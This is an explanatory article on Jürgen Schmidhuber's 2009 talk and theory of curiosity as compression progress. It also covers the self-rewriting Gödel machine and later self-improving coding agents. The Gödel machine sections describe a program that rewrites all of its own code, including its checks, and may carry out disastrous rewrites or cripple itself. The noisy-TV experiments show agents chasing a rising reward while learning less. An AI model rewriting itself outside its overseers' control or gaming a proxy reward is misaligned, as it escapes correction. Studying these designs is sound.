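# Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2009 Singularity Summit talk on compression progress

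## The talk and its examples from science, art, music and jokes

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist who works on machine learning, which means making programs that improve with experience. On 3 October 2009 he gave a talk in New York titled "Compression Progress: The Algorithmic Principle Behind Curiosity, Creativity, Art, Science, Music, Humor". The principle is a kind of reward that an observer, whether a person or a program, gets from learning to describe its data more briefly than before. Schmidhuber holds that science, art, music and jokes are by-products of pursuing this reward. The talk is also part of debates about what goals to give an AI, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who spoke at the same event, says he raised a counterexample from the audience.

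Schmidhuber had been co-director of IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, since 1995, and from 2004 to 2009 he was also professor of cognitive robotics in Munich, according to a speakers' agency profile, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*. In the year of the talk his team's long short-term memory, a neural network that carries information forward through long sequences, became the first network of its recurrent type to win international pattern recognition competitions. That comes from KAUST's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, the biography on the site of the Saudi university where he later worked, which also gives his main goal since the age of about 15: to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. (His Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile, belongs to the same ambition.)

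Schmidhuber was at home at the Singularity Summit. The Singularity is the supposed moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change escapes our control. The Kurzweil Library's *The Future of Machine Intelligence* (March 2009) reported that Schmidhuber expected it in 2040, five years earlier than the inventor Ray Kurzweil did. Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence founded the Summit in 2006, according to *Singularity Summit*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute was later renamed. The fourth Summit took place on 3 and 4 October 2009 at the 92nd Street Y. Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, a report for Forbes, put the attendance at more than 800 and the price of a weekend ticket at $498. An attendee's copy of the programme, *Conference sessions* (2009), lists Schmidhuber's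 talk at 2:20 on Saturday afternoon, straight after lunch, and the next session at 3:00.

The talk survives as a recording. Schmidhuber's web page *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation*, which he was still extending in 2012, lists a 40-minute original video, the same length as his slot, and cuts of 20 and 10 minutes. MIRI's archive has an audio file but no transcript, although it has transcripts of five other sessions from that year, and no transcript seems to have appeared elsewhere. Written accounts of the talk cover only its title, its general topics (novelty, patterns, creativity) and the manner of delivery. The individual examples below, as worded here, come from the web page and from *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), a paper that Schmidhuber first posted in December 2008 and revised the following April. He was giving versions of the same argument at several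 venues in those years, so the talk probably used many of the same examples, but neither text is a record of it.

### Why learning is the reward

Compression means encoding data in fewer bits by exploiting its regularities. A file in which the digits 01 repeat five hundred times takes up a thousand bits if stored digit by digit, but far fewer if stored as an instruction to repeat 01 five hundred times. A thousand tosses of a fair coin almost never allow such a saving. Prediction is much the same thing as compression, because an observer needs extra bits only for the data it fails to predict.

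Schmidhuber's observer has two parts. The first is a compressor, which predicts and encodes the observer's whole history of actions and sensations and improves by learning. The second chooses actions, using reinforcement learning to find out by trial and error which ones bring the most reward over time. The original idea is to reward the second part whenever the compressor learns to encode the same history in fewer bits than before. The reward is the number of bits saved. This saving is compression progress, and Schmidhuber calls the reward intrinsic to distinguish it from external reward such as food.

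*Driven by Compression Progress* reduces this to four steps: store everything, keep trying to compress it, reward each improvement in compression, and choose actions that will bring more of that reward. Schmidhuber defends storing everything by estimating that half of the brain's storage capacity, at no more than 6 bits per synapse, could hold a lifetime of sensory input at roughly the data rate of a watchable movie.

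The agent is rewarded for *progress* in compressing its data. An agent that sits in the dark soon predicts its visual input perfectly. Its data is then as compressible as possible, but the agent is bored because its compressor can no longer improve. An agent facing a screen of white noise is bored for the same reason, although it can predict nothing. By the usual measure of information theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, the noise is full of surprise because each new dot is unpredictable. Schmidhuber rejects that measure as an account of what surprises or interests anyone. In his account, data holds an observer's attention when it has a regularity that the observer has not yet found but can find.

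Schmidhuber also distinguishes the beautiful from the interesting. He calls something beautiful to an observer when the observer can encode it briefly using what it already knows. A person who has seen many faces remembers something like a prototype face and needs to store only how each new face differs from it, so a face close to the prototype takes little information to encode and is therefore beautiful. Schmidhuber adds that this explains why many people prefer faces like their own, which they see in the mirror every day. A beautiful thing stays interesting only while the observer is still learning what makes it simple, after which it becomes dull but remains beautiful. Interest is therefore the rate at which beauty grows, and Schmidhuber writes it as a formula for the reward.

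### From falling apples to juggling balls

Physics provides a clear example. Suppose someone films a falling apple and records that it has dropped about 4.9, 19.6, 44.1 and 78.5 centimeters after successive tenths of a second. Without a theory, an observer has to store each figure separately. With Newton's law of gravity, the observer can store the law once and then, for each fall, only the starting conditions and the small measurement errors. The law itself takes up some bits, but it also applies to every other apple and to the moon. Newton's predictions still left discrepancies, such as a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, that an observer had to store as exceptions. Einstein's general relativity made further compression progress by accounting for many of them in one compact theory.

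Schmidhuber says that if the universe's history is computable, its simplest explanation is the shortest program that outputs it. The length of the shortest program that outputs some data is called the data's Kolmogorov complexity, and no general method exists for finding that program. Physicists therefore work piece by piece, looking for a description shorter than the best one so far. An unusually large saving counts as a discovery. He writes that when physicists are not pursuing external reward, they are simply following their drive for compression progress.

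Compression is hard to fault as a description of what a good theory achieves, and one could count the bits saved. It is a much less secure explanation of why Newton or anyone else looked for such a theory, because a law can be shorter than the data without that being what attracted its discoverer. The other examples depend more on this claim about motivation. Schmidhuber concedes that science states the regularity formally, whereas someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without being able to say which memories have become easier to compress.

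Schmidhuber asks which piece of music a listener would choose to hear next. The listener wants a melody with somewhat unexpected harmonies or beats that is still familiar enough for a new pattern to emerge quickly. A piece the listener has just heard fifty times in a row is too predictable, and one whose rhythm and tonality are both unfamiliar sounds arbitrary. The chosen piece will eventually become boring too. Schmidhuber applies the same reasoning to Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music, which is less popular than pop songs, presumably because its structure is less obvious to most listeners. People with some training in its rules tend to appreciate it more. This remark about training is more valuable than the rest of the passage because it links a difference in taste to a difference in knowledge, which can be checked.

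Schmidhuber's example from visual art is his own 1997 drawing *Femme Fractale*, a woman's figure made entirely of circular arcs. The construction starts with the circular frame and a second circle of the same size centered on the frame's left edge. Each point where two equal circles meet becomes the center of two more, one the same size and one half as large. Each arc in the drawing is part of one of these circles and runs between two meeting points. A very short program can therefore draw the whole figure, although Schmidhuber says that finding a satisfactory set of arcs took him a long time and thousands of frustrating trials. He reports that many observers enjoy discovering the drawing's patterns as their eyes move over it.

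Perhaps they do, but the short program shows only that the drawing is compressible. The theory is about what goes on in the viewer, and few viewers could work out the rule about centers and half-sized circles by looking. They may notice that the curves belong together, which may save them some bits, or they may like the drawing because it is a picture of a woman. We can't tell which is true from how the drawing was constructed.

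The joke is the most ambitious example, because the learning has to happen in about a second. It reads, "Biological organisms are driven by the 'Four Big F's': Feeding, Fighting, Fleeing, Mating." In Schmidhuber's account, the reader's compressor has already learned regularities in letters and words, so the sentence takes fewer bits to store than random characters would. After three words beginning with F, the reader expects a fourth, which would take no extra bits. The last word is "Mating" instead, and the failed prediction means that more bits are needed. The compressor then quickly finds the pattern that relates the last word to the earlier text and to what the reader already knew, and the encoding of the sentence shrinks again. Schmidhuber identifies the fun with the bits saved, which may be enough to make the reader continue in the hope of another joke.

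Earlier theories of humor also emphasized surprise, but according to Schmidhuber they leave out the discovery of a pattern in what surprised us. He has a point. Replacing "Mating" with "Tuesday" violates the expectation at least as badly, yet nobody laughs, because there is nothing to work out. His account explains well how getting a joke differs from merely being startled. It is less good at explaining how a joke differs from a crossword clue, which also misleads the solver and makes sense a moment later, but seldom makes anyone laugh out loud. It also gives no special role to the rudeness of the missing word, which a comedian might consider the most important part of the joke.

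After laughter, Schmidhuber turns to grinning. He learned to juggle three balls when he was past 25. At first he could keep them up for perhaps one second, then two, then four, until eventually he could juggle properly. Juggling teachers recommend practicing in front of a mirror, and in the mirror he noticed "an idiotic grin" whenever he made progress. Later he saw his small daughter grin the same way when she first managed to stand. He interprets the grin as a sign of intrinsic reward. The sight and feel of oneself juggling is a new stream of data, unlike the sight of somebody else juggling, and it is pleasing until the compressor gets used to it. The timing of the grin fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that he wanted to juggle and was pleased to be succeeding. People learning a skill nearly always get better at the task and at predicting their own sensations at the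 same time, so the anecdote doesn't show which kind of progress caused the grin.

### An ideal ratio, or a moving observer

Many others had tried to explain beauty mathematically before Schmidhuber. In 1933 the American mathematician George Birkhoff proposed a measure that compared an object's order with its complexity, and from the 1960s writers such as Max Bense and Abraham Moles applied information theory. Schmidhuber says these earlier approaches all looked for an "ideal" ratio between the expected and the unexpected in an aesthetic object. In his own theory, which has no such ratio, the value of an aesthetic experience depends on how much a particular observer learns from the object at a particular time.

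The song played fifty times illustrates this advantage. People tire of songs, and they come to like music that once sounded to them like noise. The proportion of order to complexity alone can't explain these changes, because it is the same at the fiftieth playing of a recording as at the first. A theory that includes a learning observer can accommodate both, but it requires knowing the observer. *Driven by Compression Progress* acknowledges that any objective theory of good art "must take the subjective observer as a parameter".

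### Two bloggers in the audience

The press mostly wrote about other speakers. Myers named Brad Templeton's talk on robotic cars as a crowd favorite and did not mention Schmidhuber. The press reports that Andy Ross excerpted in *Singularity Summit 2009* focus on Kurzweil, Thiel and the philosopher David Chalmers. Two bloggers who reviewed the talks gave opinions on Schmidhuber's.

Razib Khan, then blogging for Discover, commented briefly on nearly every talk in *Singularity Summit 2009* and called Schmidhuber's "probably my favorite presentation". He found Schmidhuber really funny and thought that even people who disagreed with his main argument had to admit he argued "with aplomb". Khan had come across the ideas before and was still thinking about the part on novelty and patterns.

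Ari Schulman covered the Summit live for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal of technology and society. He thought most of the first day dry but listed Schmidhuber's talk among the few "very good and notable" ones, calling it lively and thought-provoking, though he also wrote that he "frankly thought it was mostly bunk". His earlier live post on the talk, headlined "Asking too much of 'compression'", opened by describing Schmidhuber's immediate stage presence and charming German accent. When the videos came out in November, The New Atlantis recommended this one as "lively and engaging, if silly".

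These two impressions, from a hall of 800, agree about the delivery but are not evidence for the theory. The headline does, however, point to a difficulty that recurs in the examples.

### Whether the examples were bound to fit

Each of the everyday examples starts from a known outcome and infers what the compressor did. If a reader laughed at a joke, the compressor must have saved some bits. If a listener loves a difficult new piece, it had a learnable pattern, and if the listener hates it, the pattern was too hard, too familiar or absent. Predicting the response would require knowing beforehand what that person's compressor already contained and how fast it could learn, which nobody can say about a person. *Driven by Compression Progress* explicitly states that the framework specifies the objectives of a curious system and leaves the choice of compressor open. That is sensible for a general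 framework, but it means the framework alone makes no testable prediction about how a listener will respond to Schönberg.

Schmidhuber has a second way to answer counterexamples. Some pleasures last long after the learning has stopped. People play the same record for decades, or enjoy a hot bath on a cold day, without discovering anything new. He attributes such pleasures to external reward or memories of it, as when somebody loves a song because of a first kiss. The distinction is reasonable, but he could give the same answer about any much-loved old song. Unless someone has an independent way to tell the two kinds of pleasure apart, lasting pleasure can never count against the theory.

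Schmidhuber qualifies his theory by claiming to explain only "essential aspects" of science, art, music and jokes, a phrase that appears in the full title of the 2008 paper and on the web page. This qualification answers some objections. Even if the rudeness of the missing word contributes to the "Four Big F's" joke, compression progress may still be one essential aspect of it, and the same applies to the woman in the drawing. The qualification doesn't answer the objection about the compressor, because even an explanation of one aspect of a joke has to be falsifiable. Schmidhuber also makes broader claims. The title of the talk refers to *the* algorithmic principle behind six large human activities, and in the paper he postulates that making and attentively perceiving all kinds of artwork are "just by-products" of the drive. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic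 Discounting*, took even the narrower wording to imply that a general-purpose AI with this drive built in might come to show the same curiosity, creativity and humor, but added two caveats.

Schmidhuber credits the psychologist Jean Piaget with having explained children's exploration much earlier. In Piaget's terms, a child fits new experience into old schemas, which resembles compression, and adapts the schemas when they fail, which resembles improving the compressor. *Driven by Compression Progress* criticizes Piaget's informal ideas for lacking the detail a programmer would need to implement them. That standard seems rather severe, but it is fair to apply it to Schmidhuber's own examples. His stories about the joke and the juggling are informal in the same way, because they refer to a compressor without providing one.

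The objection has limits, because one can predict how a person's interest should change without specifying that person's compressor. Pure noise should never become absorbing, however long someone watches it. Interest in a learnable pattern should rise while predictions improve and fall once they are perfect, and teaching people the rules of twelve-tone music should change what they enjoy. Experiments could prove each of these predictions wrong if the experimenter measured learning separately from pleasure, for instance by having people predict what comes next and separately asking how much they are enjoying themselves. Schmidhuber called his everyday evidence "anecdotal" and proposed roughly this kind of experiment.

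With an artificial observer the difficulty is smaller still, since somebody has to write the compressor down before the program sees any data.

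## The mathematics of the reward and the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's formulas measure everything in bits. On his web page, Schmidhuber writes O(t) for the state of an observer O at time t, which includes whatever its compressor has learned by then. The beauty of some data D for that observer is minus the number of bits it needs to encode D:

B(D, O(t)) = −(number of bits O needs to encode D at time t)

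The minus sign makes short encodings beautiful. (The main text of *Driven by Compression Progress* leaves it out, which would make white noise the most beautiful thing there is.) Interestingness is the change in beauty from one time step to the next:

I(D, O(t)) = B(D, O(t)) − B(D, O(t−1))

Suppose an observer receives three streams of 10,000 bits each. The first is all zeros, which the observer already knows how to encode briefly. The second records coin tosses. The third is a random block of 400 bits repeated 25 times, but the observer has not yet noticed the repetition. The calculations below ignore the few bits needed to write "repeat 25 times".

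| Stream | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Repeated block | 10,000 | 400 | 9,600 |

The stream of zeros is the most beautiful but yields no reward. The repeated block yields 9,600 bits, but only once. If the observer learns in stages, reducing the length to 6,000 bits and later to 400, it earns 4,000 and then 5,600, which is the same total. Because the reward subtracts losses as well as adding gains, an observer that forgets the pattern loses 9,600 bits, so it can't gain by forgetting and relearning.

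The intrinsic reward at time t is the interestingness of the observer's whole history up to t. A function g combines it with any external reward to give the total reward r(t). In the simplest case, g adds the two. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of r(t) from the present until its death. Adding bits of compression progress to external rewards such as food or money requires a conversion rate, which the theory doesn't supply, so someone has to choose one.

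### Running both compressors on the same history

Computing the simple difference requires both code lengths at every time step. The appendix to *Driven by Compression Progress* gives a procedure for obtaining them. The agent saves a copy of its history so far and measures the copy's code length under its current compressor. A learning algorithm then tries to improve the compressor. Finally, the agent encodes the same copy with the new compressor, and the reward is the old code length minus the new one.

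The old and new compressors must be compared on the same copy of the history because the history keeps growing. Suppose the agent's records compressed to 20,000 bits yesterday. Since then it has recorded 1,000 bits of noise and found a regularity that saves 300 bits in the older records. Its records now take up 20,700 bits, which looks like a loss of 700. But the old compressor would have needed 21,000 bits for today's history, so the progress is 300 bits.

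This procedure differs from the simple formula in its timing. Each measurement may take many time steps, and the learning may take even longer, partly during "sleep". An agent might look at a pattern in the morning and receive the reward in the evening while facing a blank wall. Its reinforcement learning algorithm then has to credit the reward to the pattern rather than the wall, which Schmidhuber admits may be a heavy burden.

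The two versions can also count different things. The simple formula counts the bits needed given what the observer already knows. Taken literally, it would reward an observer for memorizing the coin tosses, because a short reference to the memorized stream would then be enough to identify them. The appendix's basic measure is the length of the entire program that reproduces the history, so anything memorized still takes up space in the program and brings no reward. An alternative measure adds the logarithm of the program's running time, so saving one bit is worth as much as halving the time. An agent can then also make progress by finding a faster way to reproduce the same data.

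### Why a perfect compressor would earn nothing

The best possible compressor would reduce any history to its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Trying all programs in order of length doesn't work, because some of them run forever and no general method can tell which ones.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, we could build it into a slightly larger program that goes through all possible strings and prints the first whose complexity, in bits, far exceeds the larger program's length. That program would then have printed a string that no program so short can print, which is a contradiction.

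Even if someone could build a perfect compressor, it would never generate any reward. It would encode the repeated block in 400 bits at first sight and never do better, so the difference in compressed length between one time step and the next would always be zero. On this theory, an observer can make a scientific discovery or get a joke only if its compression can still improve.

The total reward from a fixed piece of data can't exceed the data's initial code length minus its Kolmogorov complexity. But an agent can't compute this limit. In general, it can never be sure that a stream that looks random has no remaining pattern, so it has to judge from experience. Schmidhuber expects it to lose interest in data that seems likely to stay incompressible, or that would take more effort to compress than other data.

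### Choosing what to do next

The reward formula doesn't specify how the agent should act. Each source of reward runs out as the agent learns from it, and the agent has to predict this decline to move on in time. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to do this optimally.

AIXI, a model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is in theory the best choice. It weights and combines the predictions of all computable hypotheses about its environment, then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. This requires unlimited computing power. Hutter's time-limited version considers only programs up to a chosen length and running time, but each extra bit of permitted length doubles the number of programs it may have to run at every step. His universal search method, HSEARCH, solves any well-defined problem nearly as fast as the fastest program that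 provably solves it, apart from a fixed delay that may be enormous.

An agent that maximized external reward perfectly would explore whenever exploring increased that reward, and would need no separate reward for curiosity. *Driven by Compression Progress* accepts this and defends curiosity as a shortcut. Real agents have limited computing time and seldom receive external reward, so a designer can save them a great deal of learning by building curiosity in. The paper assumes that understanding the past helps with later tasks, and it explicitly ignores the possibility that curiosity will "kill the cat". This assumption is reasonable for many environments, but the mathematics doesn't establish it.

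### The Gödel machine

HSEARCH and the time-limited version of AIXI both search for proofs using fixed code that can't make itself faster. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that can rewrite any of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability.

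The initial program deals with the environment by some ordinary method, which may be mediocre, while also searching for proofs about its own future performance. The search starts from axioms that the designer supplies. They describe how each instruction changes the hardware's state, what the designer knows about the environment, the costs of actions, and the rules of arithmetic and probability. They also include the utility function, which scores outcomes and which the machine acts to maximize, and a description of the initial program itself. A program can contain its own description without circularity, just as some programs print their own code.

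The searcher tests small programs that write proofs. It uses a version of a method by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which divides the running time among all candidates and gives shorter ones a larger share. A candidate can extend its proof only by permitted steps, such as quoting an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so it can't produce an invalid proof. It also proposes a piece of code to switch to. The machine makes the switch when a proof ends in a theorem of this form:

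utility of switching at time t₁ > utility of not switching at time t₁

If enough time remains before t₁, the machine hands control to the new code, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. The proof only has to show which utility is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. It may be easy to prove that the gain from this change over a long life outweighs the brief time spent making it.

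Not switching includes continuing the search, which might find a better rewrite later. If waiting had higher utility than switching, the inequality would be false. This is essentially the whole proof of Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, which states that carrying out a proven rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. The theorem holds for any utility function that can be formalized, if the axioms are consistent.

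A rewrite is "globally optimal" only in comparison with what the present searcher would go on to do, and a far better program may exist that the searcher would never find. The axioms can also be false even if they are consistent. If the designer has described the environment wrongly, the machine may prove that a disastrous rewrite is an improvement and carry it out.

The Gödel machine accepts any formal utility function, so *Driven by Compression Progress* proposes using the expected sum of future intrinsic rewards for compression progress. The machine would then rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would bring more compression progress over the rest of its lifetime. This requires a computable reward, which is another reason to use a limited compressor.

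Someone asked Schmidhuber whether the machine could cheat by adopting a bogus utility function with huge rewards. He answered that it could change its utility function only after proving the change useful according to the *present* one. This rule protects any goal from tampering, including a badly chosen one. He also notes that in some environments the machine would maximize reward by becoming stupid. If the task is to repeat one pleasurable action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

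### What the machine cannot prove

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. So even with unlimited time, a Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber replies that humans would be no better off in such cases. But people routinely adopt changes without proof after a few good trials, which the machine's rule forbids.

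The time the search takes is a more practical obstacle. Suppose a proof-writing program is 20 instructions long, with two possible instructions at each place, and needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof. It gets about a millionth of the running time, so the search may take a billion steps. With 100 instructions, the search may take around 10³³ steps, and a computer performing a trillion steps a second would need thousands of times the age of the universe. Schmidhuber's theorem about the searcher's efficiency treats this slowdown as a constant factor, because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could in principle reduce the slowdown by improving its searcher, but the original slow searcher has to find the proof for the first improvement.

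Self-reference causes a further difficulty. Schmidhuber holds that a proof in favor of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites it leads to. To give such a proof, the machine may need to show that its successor will only prove true things. If the successor uses the same axioms, the machine must use those axioms to prove their own soundness, which a consistent system of this kind generally cannot do. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied this problem in a formal-logic model in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Naive designs in that model either failed to approve even harmless rewrites or reasoned wrongly in a way that let the agent put off an important task forever. This result concerns one model and doesn't refute the optimality theorem, which applies only to rewrites the machine has proved to be useful, but it suggests that there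 may be few such rewrites.

### From proof to testing

Ten years after the proposal, the Gödel machine had still not been built. In the MIRI interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink, who had worked on the design with Schmidhuber, described an actual implementation as "currently ongoing work". According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the machine was not feasible until powerful agents based on large language models arrived. The systems that were then named after it do not require proof.

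Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice, so they test the changes instead. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with simple tools for running commands and editing files. The agent reads the logs of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature for itself and writes the code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code. Any archived version can become the parent of another, but those with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to be chosen.

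After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7% in a separate run. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. When the researchers prevented the agent that wrote the changes from improving, progress soon tapered off, which is good evidence that improving that agent helped. With a newer language model that was not used during the run, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same model.

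The system differs from the original design in other ways besides its use of tests. Its archive kept two versions that scored lower than their parents, and both were ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent. The underlying language model and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed, whereas a Gödel machine may rewrite everything. Each SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

Schmidhuber and his colleagues had already tested self-modifications in the 1990s, with an algorithm that undid a program's changes to itself unless its rate of reward had since increased. In 2003 he called the Gödel machine "theoretically much more powerful". Two decades later he co-authored *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026, first posted in October 2025), which describes a system that again relies on testing. The paper notes that a high-scoring agent may have worse descendants than a mediocre one,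 so the system chooses parents by the pooled test results of an agent and all its descendants so far. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, this estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with how good an agent's descendants turned out to be, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin version's measure.

Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of a lineage's potential would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions, though their actual system can only estimate that potential. The theorem assumes that proofs take no resources, that the agent can repeat its trials, that each rewrite uses exactly one unit of the budget and that only the final agent's score counts. The original machine had to fit its proof search into a single life with no second attempts, so the theorem leaves out much of what made the problem hard.

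Starting from the same agent, the Huxley version reached 56.7% on the 60 tasks and the Darwin version 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The saving in computation is more convincing, since the Huxley version used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin version 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark that both teams used, the Huxley version raised its agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

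Later versions have scored higher. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare several of its own attempts, or another lineage's attempt at the same task, before it edits its code. Their system raised an open-weight model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the software around the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports 78.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, against 56.7% for the Huxley version, but the two used different language models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the new method alone.

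The Darwin, Huxley and Mendel machines all maximize a test score, which in Schmidhuber's terms is external reward. None of them receives reward for compression progress.

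## Experiments with curious machines and people

Schmidhuber had been working on curious programs for almost twenty years when he gave the talk. On his web page, he lists four designs from 1991 to 2002. All four learn to predict something and choose their actions by reinforcement learning, but they are rewarded for different things.

### Reward for errors and reward for improvement

The first agent earned reward whenever its neural network predicted the next sensory input wrongly. Errors show where the network still has something to learn, and they shrink as it learns, so the agent should get bored and move on. But Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that this fails if part of the environment is random. The network never stops making errors there, so the agent keeps earning reward.

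Suppose an agent can look at either a patterned wall or a television showing static. Its prediction errors for the wall are 8, 4, 2 and 1 on the first four looks and zero after that. For the static, the error is 5 on every look. If the reward is the error itself, the agent gets a total of 15 from the wall. It gets the same amount from three looks at the static, and 5 more from every look after that. If the reward is the *reduction* in error, the agent gets a total of 8 from the wall and nothing from the static. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore keeps watching the static, while one rewarded for progress should leave once its predictions have failed to improve.

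The second agent earned reward for improving its predictions. A "confidence" network learned to estimate how wrong the predictor would be in each situation, and the reward was the drop in that estimate after learning. The agent moved around a two-dimensional world of 100 states, which responded to its actions partly at random. Its error in predicting the non-random responses fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because it soon found the states where its predictions could still improve. Schmidhuber reported a comparison only with random search, not with the error-rewarded agent, so the experiment didn't directly show that rewarding improvement works better than rewarding error.

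### Information gain and betting

The third agent earned reward for information gain. *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995) tested it in a world of ten states with ten actions in each. In the first nine states, nine actions did nothing and the tenth moved the agent to the next state. In the last state, every action sent the agent to one of the ten states at random. The agent counted outcomes to estimate their probabilities, and its reward was how much each new outcome changed the estimates. The table gives the remaining gap between the estimated and true probabilities, which started at 204.93.

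| Actions taken | Random search | Reward for information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.97 | 65.49 |
| 4,096 | 2.74 | 5.30 |
| 16,384 | 4.11 | 2.30 |
| 262,144 | 1.07 | 0.35 |

Random search was far better at first, because the curious agent needed thousands of actions to find out where the reward was. Curiosity had a larger advantage in a world with 100 states and 100 actions, where the curious agent reached almost complete knowledge after 26 million actions and random search after 1.6 billion.

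The curious agent learned to hurry to the only random state. Unlike the static in the earlier example, this state gave the agent something to learn, because it was estimating probabilities rather than trying to predict each outcome. Although it could never know where its next action would lead, it could learn that all ten destinations were equally likely. Each further visit changed its estimates less, so the reward faded.

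Storck and colleagues also mention experiments in which curiosity sped up the learning of a task in one environment and slowed it down in another. On his web page, Schmidhuber mentions only the benefit, that intrinsic reward can substantially accelerate goal-directed learning. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a research agenda based on the same kind of reward, treats the benefit as a hypothesis. Csaky would count it as evidence against the hypothesis if agents became better at predicting their environment but not at controlling it.

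In the fourth design, two modules invent small computational experiments and bet on the results. They look for experiments on which their predictions differ, and the winner gains exactly what the loser loses. Each module therefore gains from results that it can predict and its opponent can't. Once both can predict a result, neither can gain by betting on it. The system also accounts for how much computation the learning takes.

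Schmidhuber (2010) acknowledged that the practical versions so far were not universal and relied on approximations. The theory in the talk requires the reward to be the number of bits saved on the agent's whole history, and none of the four rewards was calculated this way. The early experiments show that rewards closely related to compression progress can guide exploration in small artificial worlds.

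### Measuring progress in larger networks

Researchers later named the difficulty with random screens the noisy-TV problem. Experiments that Yuri Burda and colleagues published in 2019 found that reward for surprise works well in deterministic environments and fails in random ones, according to Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compared several rewards with and without noise. In one test, the noise came from an extra action that froze a simulated car and replaced its sensor readings with random numbers. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. An agent rewarded for prediction error covered 91% of the regions without noise and 13% with it. Coverage for the agent rewarded for learning progress fell only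 from 77% to 67%. It was the best of seven methods with noise, but four of the others beat it without noise.

Hou and colleagues' agent resembles the one from 1991. A second network learns to estimate the previous version of the predictor's expected error, and the reward is that estimate minus the current version's actual error. Hou and colleagues prove that keeping the old version and comparing the two directly, which may seem simpler, can give a negative reward even when the predictor has learned something. With their method, an agent scored within 20 million steps in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are rare. An earlier method that rewards a form of prediction error needed 50 million.

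Measuring progress becomes harder as networks grow. The most direct method would be to test the network before and after training it on one new observation. Doing this throughout an agent's life requires a great deal of extra training, which Elmoznino and colleagues consider impractical at scale. Networks also usually learn from many examples at once, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that this makes it very difficult to identify which examples caused an improvement. They add that a network may learn a lot from an example one day and nothing from it the next, so any estimate of what is worth learning soon goes out of date.

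### Using a model that learns without training

One possible shortcut is in-context learning. A trained sequence model, such as a large language model, can make better predictions when its input includes more examples, even though its weights stay fixed. Elmoznino and colleagues, most of them at Google, investigated whether such a model could supply the reward for a separate program that chooses actions. In their main proposal, the reward for an observation is how much worse the model predicts everything that comes afterwards when that observation is hidden from it.

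They proved that no reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions can equal the true information gain in every environment. The problem arises when one state affects the next. If an agent sees a ball on the left of the screen, it can predict the next frame better because it knows where the ball is, even if it has learned nothing about how balls move. Hiding the observation removes both kinds of knowledge, so the two can't be separated in the reward. Schmidhuber's own measure, the improvement in predicting the observation just made, can't in general be calculated from an in-context learner's predictions.

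Both rewards can be calculated when each trial is independent of the one before, as when a researcher chooses which sample to test next. The reward based on hiding observations then approaches the true information gain as the series of trials gets longer.

In one experiment, agents had to learn an unknown function by choosing points on a map to measure, and some tiles of the map gave much noisier measurements than others. Agents trained to seek surprise preferred the noisy tiles and ended up knowing less about the function than agents that chose points at random. The surprise-seeking agents' knowledge got worse as training went on, even though their reward was rising. Agents rewarded for progress did as well as agents trained directly on the final test.

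The researchers also used the code-breaking game Mastermind. In the ordinary game, seeking surprise worked about as well as seeking progress. They then picked one color in each game and made the feedback partly random for any guess containing it. The surprise-seeking agents now did worse than random guessing, while the progress-seeking agents still did well. A third game, about the effects of potions on stones, gave a similar result.

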